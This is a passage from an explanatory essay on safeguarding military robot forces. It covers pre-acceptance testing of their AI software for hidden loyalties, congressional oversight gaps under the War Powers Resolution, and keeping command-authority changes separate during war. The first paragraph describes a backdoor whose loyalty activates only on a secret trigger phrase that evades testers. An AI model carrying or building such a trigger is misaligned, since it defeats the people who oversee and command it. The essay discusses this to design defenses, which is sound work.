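Independent testers could search the software for hidden loyalties before the army accepts it. They would need the model, its training records and permission to give it illegal orders. A test can reveal a hidden loyalty but can't prove that none exists, because a designer could make the loyalty take effect only after a secret phrase that the testers never try. The testers would also have to check that the robots in service ran the software they had examined.

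Legislatures can demand reports, refuse money and limit wars. The US Congress requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. But lawmakers wrote some older checks on the assumption that soldiers would be in danger. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011, the Obama administration kept bombing Libya with aircraft and drones past the deadline. It argued that the operation did not count as hostilities, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. A president with a robot army could make the same argument about a much larger war, unless Congress rewrote the law to cover machines.

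### Can the safeguards survive an emergency?

Governments tend to drop such limits when they are frightened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. The need for speed can also concentrate authority, as it has with nuclear weapons. The United States requires at least two people to carry out a launch, but the president alone can order one, since a warning of incoming missiles may leave only minutes to decide. An army that expected enemy robots to attack at machine speed would have a similar reason to let one person command its own robots.

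Robots also need constant changes during a war. Ukrainian workshops change their robots' radio frequencies whenever the Russians find a new way to jam them, and requiring three signatures for each change would soon leave the robots useless. A government could let engineers change radios and navigation freely, and require signatures only for changes to whom the robots obey and when they may fire. It would have to build that separation into the machines before a war, because a leader who wants full control could get it much more easily once the fighting has started.
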